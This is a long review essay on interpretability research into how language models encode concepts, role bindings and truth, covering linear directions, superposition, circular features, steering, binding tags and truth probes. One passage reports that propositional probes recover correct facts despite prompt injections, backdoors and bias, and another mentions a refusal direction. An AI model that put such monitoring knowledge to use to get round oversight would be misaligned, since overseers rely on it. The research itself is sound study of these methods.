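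Steering a concept usually requires a different vector from reading it. Suppose the offset from male to female is (1, 0) and the offset from English to French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1. But it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1, because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and none on language, because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. In this example, the best vectors for reading and changing gender are 45 degrees apart.

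Park and colleagues deal with this by measuring angles differently. They define a *causal inner product*, under which any two concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They prove that the reading and steering vectors coincide under this inner product, which they estimate from the model's stored word vectors. In LLaMA-2, a model from Meta, they found linear representations of gender, language, and the link between a country and its capital, among other concepts, but not of the relation between a part and its whole.

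These proofs apply only to the last layer, where the model only has dot products left to take. Lee and colleagues note that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. The method also depends on suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) observes that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also different chess pieces.

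### More concepts than dimensions

The activations of a mid-sized model have around 4,000 dimensions. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, the model could represent only about 4,000 concepts, far fewer than there are words in a dictionary. In *superposition*, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

*Toy Models of Superposition* studied this in a small network, which compresses a list x of n feature strengths into m numbers and then tries to restore it:

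h = Wx,  y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, three features in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If b is zero and only the first feature is active, h = (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the network restores the list perfectly. If the first two features are both active, the network recovers each at only half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and the network recovers none of them.

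Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes how the toy network represents more features as they become rarer. Concepts suit superposition because most are absent from most texts. A story about Ann lying to Pete probably doesn't involve conifers, so the directions for lying and for conifers can overlap with little interference.

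A model may still leave some concepts out. In the toy network, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, in which the network overlaps some features and drops others, from full representation, in which it keeps them all. Even when a network stores a feature, the next layer may not be able to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which an activation is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which the next layer can recover each feature with a linear probe. A network could meet the first condition but pack its features too tightly to meet the second.

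Overlap also makes concepts harder to compare. In the triangle, the cosine between any two directions is −0.5, even though the features' meanings are not opposed. A modest cosine between the directions for "lie" and "bad" could likewise result from crowding rather than a connection in meaning.

### Hierarchies of concepts

Many concepts have no natural opposite and belong to a hierarchy, as "dog" belongs to "mammal" and "mammal" to "animal". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the formal theory to such concepts. It represents "is an animal" as a vector and categories as polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes. In this theory, the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be at right angles to the vector for "animal". The paper tests the theory on more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry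 in Large Language Models* objects that these right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so finding right angles is weak evidence of hierarchy.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test that included interventions. They studied two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of each hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the activation for a child, such as "Osaka", to the activation for its parent, "Japan". Running the map backwards gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and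 Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, using only facts the models already knew.

The directions identified the correct parent in 53 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and domain. In the intervention, the researchers replaced one parent's direction with another's. For example, given "Paris is part of", they might subtract the direction for France from the activation at "Paris", add the one for Germany, and check whether "Germany" became more probable than "France". This worked in 12 to 75 per cent of cases. The gap between identifying the parent and changing the answer was widest in the largest model, Qwen3 14B, where the directions for organisms succeeded 80 per cent of the time at the first but only 12 per cent at the second. Either the model also uses something else to compute the answer, or the part it uses is not linear.

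Most of the usable information was in a subspace of about 150 to 250 dimensions, and the subspaces differed between domains. A map fitted on one domain could often still identify parents in another, but interventions with it succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Sakata and colleagues also compared the hierarchies' overall shapes, using a method that doesn't require matching individual points. Two hierarchies were typically 0.3 to 2.5 apart, while a hierarchy and a set of ordinary nouns were about 4.3 apart. Part of this resemblance may come from the method, because the hierarchies' vectors had passed through the fitted maps and the nouns' vectors had not. If the result holds, language models encode places and animals in a similar format but with different vehicles, so even concepts don't all share a mechanism in every sense.

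Representing concepts as directions also explains little about how they combine. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) still represents attributes as directions, but treats a concept as a region. "Bird" is the set of points far enough along the directions for having feathers, laying eggs and flying, and "eagle" adds the direction for hunting. Adding a requirement shrinks the region, so the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird". Xiong reports supporting evidence from animals, plants, food, events and cognition, though another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the attribute lists used as the correct answers.

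### Circles and curves

The days of the week are the best-known exception to the idea that each concept has one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded features that can be split into independent parts, such as a place's latitude and longitude, and features made of alternatives that never occur together, such as dog breeds. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either way.

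To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined the shape each group produced. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they found circles for days and months.

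A circle is well suited to calendar arithmetic. If the seven days are evenly spaced, moving two sevenths of a turn from any day adds two days, even when the week wraps from Sunday to Monday. On a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that both models use them for this arithmetic. But Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition, which suggests that a model can arrange a concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

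The circle lies in a flat plane, so Engels and colleagues still count it as linear in a broad sense. It is a counterexample only to the claim that every feature has a single dimension. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that several models represent numbers on a more complicated shape, a helix, which combines a line that tracks size with a cycle.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether such a curve is continuous. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, then moved the activation around it in equal steps. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. At layer 28, near the end of the model, the output changed more smoothly, which may be why earlier experiments in late layers suggested a continuous ring.

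Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days on the ring represent anything. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved "Monday" around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. A phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. When the model had to predict a departure time, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a separate direction, outside the plane of the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a sentence left the day uncertain ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it.

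This result fits the linear hypothesis better than the circle did. Each day has its own spoke, and the distance along the spoke reflects how definite the day is, much as if the model had packed seven overlapping directions into a plane. However, weekdays may be unusually likely to form separate states because they are discrete. Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour, and they caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model normally uses.

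### Why steering often fails

Adding a steering vector to a language model's activations often works on average, but on some questions it does nothing or has the opposite effect. If a concept were one direction, adding that direction should have much the same effect on every input. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why it often doesn't, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference in activations between answers that matched a behaviour and answers that did not.

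Two measurements predicted where steering would be more reliable. The first was how closely the individual differences agreed with their average. For example, if an honest answer shifts the activation by (1, 3) in one conversation and by (1, −3) in another, the average of (1, 0) matches neither well. The second was how well the average direction separated activations for matching answers from those for non-matching ones.

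Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is too simple to approximate how the model represents the behaviour. The results also fit a more modest explanation. A set of questions about a personality trait may mix several behaviours, each with its own direction, and the average of those directions would steer badly even if each behaviour were perfectly linear. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. So when steering succeeds, the vector a researcher finds may be only one of many that would work.

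### One hypothesis or many?

Two criticisms published in September 2026 concern what the hypothesis means, more than whether it is true. Lee and colleagues argue that one can test it only after naming a model, a location in the model, a feature and a dataset. In their definition, a feature f is linearly represented at a location if there are weights W and a constant b for which

E[ℓ(W·h(x) + b, f(x))] ≤ ε

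where h(x) is the activation for input x, ℓ measures the error, E is the average over the dataset, and ε is the error the researcher will tolerate. Showing that the model uses the representation still requires an intervention.

Each of the four choices can change the result. The Othello network seemed to represent the board badly until researchers changed the feature they looked for from a stone's colour to its owner. Training data matters too. Jack Merullo and colleagues found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose terms often appear together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. This suggests that the format of a concept depends partly on how often people write about it, though the evidence so far is correlational.

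Yao, Li and Liu (2026) go further in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, arguing that "the linear representation hypothesis" refers to several different hypotheses. An offset, a probe and one term in a superposed sum may all be lists of 4,000 numbers, but they are different mathematical objects. They can change in different ways when someone rewrites a model's activations in other units, even if the model still computes the same thing. Suppose a concept's offset and its probe are both (1, 1), so the cosine between them is 1. If we multiply the first number in every activation by ten, the offset becomes (10, 1), but the probe has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine then falls to about 0.2.

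Some of these rewritings are possible in real models. Park and colleagues showed that one can transform the final activations and the stored word vectors together without changing any probability. Yao and colleagues give a similar example for attention, where one can double every query and halve every key without changing the attention scores. More general changes also preserve the scores but alter the angles between queries and between keys, so they conclude that these angles are not facts about what a model computes. Their argument doesn't apply to angles in the residual stream, which most research on concepts studies.

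Yao and colleagues also criticise a well-known experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who reported a single direction for refusing requests. Arditi's team added a vector to the activations, which depends on the vector's length, and separately removed the activations' component along that vector, which depends only on the line it lies on. Both worked. According to Yao and colleagues, one result concerns a vector and the other a line, so they can't simply be combined as evidence for one direction.

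### What "concepts are directions" can still mean

The strong version of the hypothesis fails if a direction has to be a single line, since representing days and numbers takes more than one dimension. If "direction" can also mean a small subspace, the circle fits the hypothesis, but the claim becomes weaker with every dimension it allows. A 200-dimensional subspace could contain a tree, a ring or a set of regions, and calling it linear barely narrows down which of these the model uses.

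For many contrasts, such as male and female or French and English, there is good evidence that a linear probe can read the concept in some layer of some model and that a related vector can change it there, at least on average. The probe's vector and the one that changes the concept may differ, and neither necessarily works in another domain. "Direction" is a reasonable description of how models encode these contrasts, but "Osaka is in Japan" may be more accurately described as a linear map between subspaces.

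This narrower claim is too general to settle whether concepts share a mechanism with sentences and values. Researchers have also found directions for truth. But if "lie", "false" and "bad" each had a direction in the same model, they would share a format only in the sense that gender and language do.

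## How do language models encode who did what to whom?

In "the tiger punched the panther", the tiger is the *agent* of the punch and the panther is its *patient*. Linguists call these *thematic roles*. A reader needs both the order of the nouns and the form of the verb to identify them, because "the tiger was punched by the panther" also puts the tiger first but makes it the patient.

In longer texts, readers also have to keep track of which items belong together. Someone who reads that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie has to remember which food goes with which person. They don't have to work out who the agent is, because a pie can't love anyone. Grouping items and identifying the agent are both forms of role binding, and researchers have mostly studied them in separate experiments. The evidence about how models group items is much stronger than the evidence about how they represent agents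 and patients.

### Thematic roles in sentence vectors

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 94 simple sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", and compared each with altered versions. One version changed the grammar to the passive but kept the roles, as in "the author was saved by the lawyer". Another swapped the roles without changing the grammar, as in "the author saved the lawyer". Two control versions used near-synonyms such as "attorney" and "rescued". Lawyers and authors can plausibly save each other, so plausibility would not help a model work out who saved whom.

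The researchers ran the sentences through BERT and GPT-2 small, which have a little over 100 million weights each, and through Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have 7 and 8 billion. They took one activation vector per sentence, usually the one at the full stop. In all four models, the original sentence's vector was more similar to the swapped version's than to the passive version's. But 117 people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive version closer to the original, and rated the swapped version no closer than a control sentence with reversed roles, passive grammar and different words.

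The models' vectors could still contain the roles. In Smolensky's tensor-product code, "dog bites man" was (2, 1, 1, 3) and "man bites dog" was (1, 2, 3, 1). Suppose we add a fifth number, 3 for active sentences and −3 for passive ones. The cosine between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" is 19/24, or 0.79, but the cosine between "dog bites man" and its passive version is only 6/24, or 0.25. The sentence with the roles swapped is closer, even though the first four numbers encode the roles perfectly.

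In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for role information anywhere in the activations. They used 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, ranging from "the man gave the woman the milk" to "it was the milk that was given to the woman by the man". They trained a linear classifier on ten of the constructions to detect whether two sentences had the same agent and patient or had them reversed, then tested it on the other two. Its accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63 per cent, but results for individual pairs of constructions ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent. Because the classifier failed so badly on some constructions, it had probably learned something about grammar rather than a general code for agents.

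The researchers also trained classifiers on the attention weights between words. They could do this only for BERT, because the test needed attention in both directions and the other three models attend only to earlier words. Several of BERT's 144 heads captured the roles well. Using the best head, in layer 11 of 12, the classifier got 79 per cent of the pairs right, and its accuracy hardly depended on how much the two constructions differed. At the verb, this head attended more to the agent than to the patient in most constructions, whichever noun came first.

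For comparison, about 70 per cent of the human participants rated pairs with matching roles as more similar. This doesn't mean the head understands sentences better than people do, because the participants had no training on the task and no instruction to think about roles, while the classifier learned from thousands of labelled pairs.

Denning and colleagues conclude that models can extract thematic roles but give them less weight in their sentence representations than people do. Their results also suggest that roles may be easier to find in the relations between positions than in any single vector. But nobody intervened on the attention head, so it's unclear whether BERT uses it to make predictions. The four models are also old, and none had post-training. All the evidence about attention comes from BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words rather than to generate text from left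 to right as current chat models do.

### Newer tests of roles

More recent models do store a simple sentence's participants at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested three language models with 8 to 20 billion weights on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. Linear probes on the vector at the full stop identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. A tensor-product code fitted to the same vectors explained more than 60 per cent of their variation, compared with more than 90 per cent for models designed to produce sentence vectors.

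The code also predicts that replacing one subject with another should shift the vector in the same way, whatever the rest of the sentence is. Sentence vectors from ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, fit this prediction, with a cosine of about 0.89 between matching shifts.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones because every sentence in this test was active. The agent always came first, so a probe could succeed by identifying the first noun. A simpler code could also produce the constant shifts. If a model had one feature for "actor as subject" and an unrelated one for "actor as object", and added up the features for each sentence, the shifts would still match and the probes would still work. But the model would have no representation of the actor that recurs in both roles, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought systematicity required.

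In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested how much of this ability comes from predicting text. They trained four very small models on Wikipedia articles, then froze the layers and trained little more than a simple output layer to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by picking out words from a sentence. The models scored 36 to 45 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 24 to 26 for networks with random, untrained layers and 45 to 66 for models trained fully on the task. Text prediction therefore taught the models part of what the task requires. However, plausibility could have helped them, because the sentences weren't designed to be reversible, meaning equally plausible with the roles swapped.

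Griffiths and Musolesi also disabled neurons whose activity was associated with agents. In the two smallest models, this lowered the score for agents by two to three points, but in the largest it raised the score by 14. These figures come from single training runs, and the models received further training after losing the neurons, which may have compensated for the damage. But the same tendency appeared in other models with up to 410 million weights. Griffiths and Musolesi interpret it as a sign that larger models distribute roles more widely, so how a small model encodes a role may be a poor guide to how a large one does.

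### Binding identifiers

Experiments on grouping have relied much more on interventions. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in. The model can know from training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it can learn that Bob lives there only from the text.

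They proposed that the model labels each pair with a *binding identifier*, a tag that is independent of the words in the pair. The process has four steps:

1. The model assigns one tag to the first pair and another to the second.
2. At "Alice", the activations encode both Alice and the first tag.
3. At "France", they encode both France and the first tag.
4. When a question mentions Alice, the model finds the country that has the same tag as she does.

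If this is right, replacing a country should not disturb its pairing. Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on a second text with different people and countries, and copied the activations for its first country over those for Alice's country in the original text. The model then answered as if Alice lived in the new country, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. The researchers also altered the signals that indicate where each word is in the text, so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. The pairings barely changed, so the model was not just matching nearby words.

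The tags seem to be vectors that the model adds to its representation of each word. In symbols, the activation for a country a in pair k is

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the tag. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts. They added the difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should make Alice and Bob exchange countries. The model's accuracy on the original pairings fell from 99 per cent to zero for the first person and from 100 to 3 per cent for the second. Exchanging the tags on the people as well restored the original pairings, and accuracy returned to 97 and 99 per cent. Adding random vectors had almost no effect.

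Adding tags is a simpler operation than multiplying fillers by roles, as the tensor-product code does, but it would not work inside a single sentence vector. Suppose the model summed everything:

(Alice + b₁) + (France + b₁) + (Bob + b₂) + (Thailand + b₂)

Swapping the tags on France and Thailand leaves the sum of the vectors unchanged, so the sum does not record who lives where. The tags work because each word's vector stays at its own position, where a later step can compare it with the others. In this account, the tagged vectors can bind a person to a country only when combined with an operation that compares them.

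Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. Those models had only learned to predict text, so this kind of binding doesn't require human feedback. Tags from one task also worked in others. However, one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism, which the researchers call direct binding. Most of the experiments used only two pairs, so it's unclear what happens in longer texts.

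### Three ways to retrieve the pie

Later researchers concluded that the tag mostly records order, so that the model finds Ann's food by recalling that she was, say, the second person in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this explanation works for short lists but not for long ones. They distinguish three mechanisms for answering a question about "Ann loves pie":

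- The *positional* mechanism determines which clause the question is about and retrieves the food from that clause.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word "Ann" itself and retrieves the food that the model has bound to her.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer, "pie", which the model obtained in an earlier step.

The reflexive mechanism is useful for answering questions such as "Who loves pie?". Because "pie" comes after "Ann", the activations at "Ann" can't contain information about it, but those at "pie" can contain information about Ann. The model can therefore get a pointer to Ann from "pie" and follow it back to her name.

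In ordinary text all three mechanisms give the same answer, so the researchers had to create a conflict. They used two texts:

| | Text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second text | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the second text, saved the activation at its last token just before the model retrieved the answer, and inserted it at the same point in the original run. If the activation means "the second clause", the model should now answer "jam", the second food in the original text. If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it points to "pie", the answer should be "pie", which also appears in the original text. If it has no effect, the answer should still be "tea".

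The activation in this experiment might already contain the answer, "pie", rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which doesn't appear in the original. When they copied the activation from the same layer as before, the model did not answer "cod". This is what we would expect from a pointer, because the original text has no "cod" for it to point to. When they copied the activation from one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod". The earlier activation must therefore have contained something other than the answer.

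With 20 groups in the text, position almost alone determined the model's answers for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the correct one, which suggests that the positional signal there was imprecise. The lexical and reflexive signals were much more precise. Their relative importance depended on whether the answer came late or early in its clause.

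The researchers then fitted a formula that gives each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, whose width σ depends on the position in the list, and 1{…} is one if its condition is true and zero otherwise. The positional signal therefore supports a range of neighbouring groups, while the other two signals each support exactly one. The weights for the lexical and reflexive signals also vary with the position of the group they select.

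On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored about 0.95 against the model's actual ones. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). Leaving out the lexical term made almost no difference when the answer came first in its clause, but lowered the score to 0.75 when it came last. The 0.95 score is for one small Gemma model on one task, though results were similar for a Qwen model and other tasks. The researchers had set the three signals against each other in these runs, so the score measures how well the formula predicts the model's answers when the signals conflict, not its ordinary answers.

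The general pattern appeared on two tasks in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. The researchers tested two of those models on all ten tasks. The pattern also persisted when they put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and the lexical signal weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models often fail to use information in the middle of long texts.

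The positional mechanism is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the words made little difference, because the two teams mean different things by position. Feng and Steinhardt changed the signals for where a word was in the text, while the positional mechanism depends on whether a group came first, second or third. A model can compute that order as it processes the text and store it in the activations as a tag, which would stay the same if the word later appeared to move.

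### A grid of entities and relations

One tag per group isn't enough if the text says several things about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that state, for example, that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The facts form a table:

| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
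|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Dai and colleagues propose that the model stores each city with two indices, one for its row and one for its column. "Berlin" would have the indices (2, 2) and "Austin" (2, 1). In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they fitted a linear map from the activations at such words to the two indices. The map was almost perfectly accurate with only two to five dimensions. When they plotted the activations in two of these dimensions, they saw a rough grid, with a cell for each combination of entity and relation.

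To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?". "Perm" indicates the relation and "Jose" the entity, which together select the cell containing "Berlin". They avoided direct questions such as "Where does Jose live now?" because a model could answer those by matching words from the text. When they moved the activation at the example city towards the next relation's index, the original answer became less probable and the city in the next column became more probable. Disturbing the activations within the grid's dimensions reduced the model's accuracy, while similar changes in random dimensions had little or no effect.

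The columns encode more than the order in which relations appear. Relations with similar meanings had similar coordinates, and much of the grid remained when the researchers shuffled the facts about the later people. It is less clear that texts on different subjects share a grid. A map fitted to one subject worked unevenly on others until the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects. But they calculated a separate shift for each cell, which would make the averages of almost any two grids match.

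The cell-based account mostly complements the three mechanisms. The row index works much like the positional signal, and the column index adds the relation, which a simple list of people and foods doesn't need. Neither index corresponds to the lexical or reflexive signal, but the choice of question may have made those signals less prominent, since a direct question would have made word matching easier. The accounts would conflict only if the grid were the sole mechanism, and Dai and colleagues say that models may use others. They describe texts with three people and up to four relations. Since position becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, the middle rows of a grid with 20 people may well be unreliable too.

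### Reading propositions from activations

If a model stores which items belong together, we should be able to read whole facts from its activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a method for this. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method is meant to recover the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It first uses ordinary probes to identify the names and occupations at individual tokens, then compares their binding information to determine which occupation belongs to which name.

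This method doesn't need a separate probe for every possible fact. It can build any of the 10,000 combinations of 100 names and 100 occupations from the same parts. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, and the probes still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. But the facts came from a small, fixed set of relations and properties, so the method can't yet read arbitrary sentences.

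The probes sometimes recovered the correct facts from a text when the model's answer was wrong. Feng and colleagues found this in all three cases they tested: prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text), backdoors (triggers planted during training) and gender bias. For example, a biased model might answer that the CEO is male when the text implies that the CEO is female. On the same kind of text, Dai and colleagues' grid method identified the right person 95 per cent of the time when the text matched the stereotype and 94 per cent when it contradicted it.

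These results are evidence that a model can bind entities to the right attributes when it reads a text and still not use those bindings when it answers. They don't show that the model believes the text. WorksAs(Greg, nurse) represents what the text claims about Greg, and the model could presumably form the same representation while reading a novel or a lie.

### Directions, lookups or both?

Binding uses both directions and attention lookups. Like many concepts, the tags and grid indices are vectors or small subspaces in the activations, and adding a suitable vector changes which items the model treats as belonging together. But while a concept such as "French" can be read from one activation, working out who lives where requires comparing tags at different positions. Only attention can make this comparison, because it is the only part of the model that moves information between positions.

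The evidence about the operation is less complete than the evidence about the format, because most of these interventions changed the activations and measured the answer without tracing the steps in between. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traces a circuit that models use on texts about which object is in which box. In some tests, the researchers replaced the information that a head could copy from an earlier position. In others, they replaced the input to the head's query, which determines where the head attends. The circuit includes both kinds of connection, so some heads supply the content that later heads retrieve, while others influence where later heads attend.

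If models rely on lookups, they don't need to keep an up-to-date summary of everything they have read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked for such a summary in Llama 3.1 70B, using texts about the changing contents of seven boxes. Probes on the final token found no consistent record of the contents of all the boxes. This fits a model that leaves information at earlier positions and collects what it needs when asked a question, although the probes could also have failed because they were designed to find the wrong kind of record.

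None of this shows how models distinguish "Ann lied to Pete" from "Pete lied to Ann". In the experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, people and foods came from separate word lists, so a model that had found the right group could pick the answer by its category. The grid comes closer to a real role, because Austin and Berlin are both cities and only the relation distinguishes them. But Ann and Pete are both people in the same clause, so grouping them together doesn't identify which of them lied. A stronger test would patch activations between active, passive and swapped sentences in a current model and check whether its answer about who lied follows the roles or the word order.

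## Do language models encode truth in one way?

Propositions can be true or false, but concepts can't. If a model has an internal signal that separates true propositions from false ones, it encodes a property that only propositions have. If it uses the same signal for every subject, it encodes propositions about geography, arithmetic and morality at least partly by the same mechanism.

Such a signal is different from the concept of truth, which a model needs to understand the word "true". That word can appear in a false sentence, such as "It is true that Paris is in Japan".

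### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for this signal in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used simple, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger and what a Spanish word means.

They first used activation patching to find where a model stores the truth of a statement. They gave it a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Copying in activations at the city's name and at the end of the prompt moved the answer towards "TRUE", as expected. So did copying them in at the statement's last word and full stop, where a left-to-right model first has access to the whole statement.

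At that position, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting direction often separated true from false statements on other subjects too. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish translations. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) later trained a classifier on the wording alone, and it was 49 per cent accurate on the same transfer. The probes must therefore have used something other than similar wording.

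The probes might have detected probable text instead of truth, since true sentences are often more probable than false ones. But "not" can reverse this. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to detect probable text, and these did worse than chance at telling true sentences from false ones on datasets where the false ones tended to be more probable.

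Interventions also changed the models' judgements. The researchers added the truth direction to the activations for false statements and scored the effect from 0, if nothing changed, to 1, if the model then called the statements true as confidently as it did real truths. In the 13-billion-weight model, a direction from statements about cities scored 0.85 when added to false statements about Spanish translations and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. A direction for probable text scored 0.70 when added and 0.54 when subtracted, perhaps because correct translations are also probable. The interventions are therefore weaker evidence than the probes are that the models represent truth separately from probability.

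Marks and Tegmark also caution that they can't distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed.

### The problem with "not"

Earlier truth probes struggled with negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two published methods and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways, such as from ordinary statements to the same statements with "not" inserted.

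Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe could confuse truth with close association. Suppose one number in the activation vector records whether a statement is true, and another records whether its two places are closely associated:

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |

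The difference between true and false is (2, 2) for the affirmative statements and (2, −2) for the negated ones. These directions are at right angles, so a probe along (2, 2) gives both negated statements a score of zero. If the association signal were twice as strong, the probe would point along (2, 4). It would then give "Paris is not in France" a score of 6 and "Paris is not in Japan" a score of −6, scoring the false statement above the true one. Training on all four statements fixes this, because the average difference is then (2, 0), which depends only on truth.

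Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a similar structure in several families of models. One direction pointed from false to true for every statement, while another pointed from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Probes trained only on affirmative statements had learned a mixture of the two directions.

The relative importance of these directions changes as a model processes a statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. In later layers, the general direction explained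 more than the other. The two-dimensional structure may therefore be a stage in working out whether a statement is true, rather than the model's final representation of truth.

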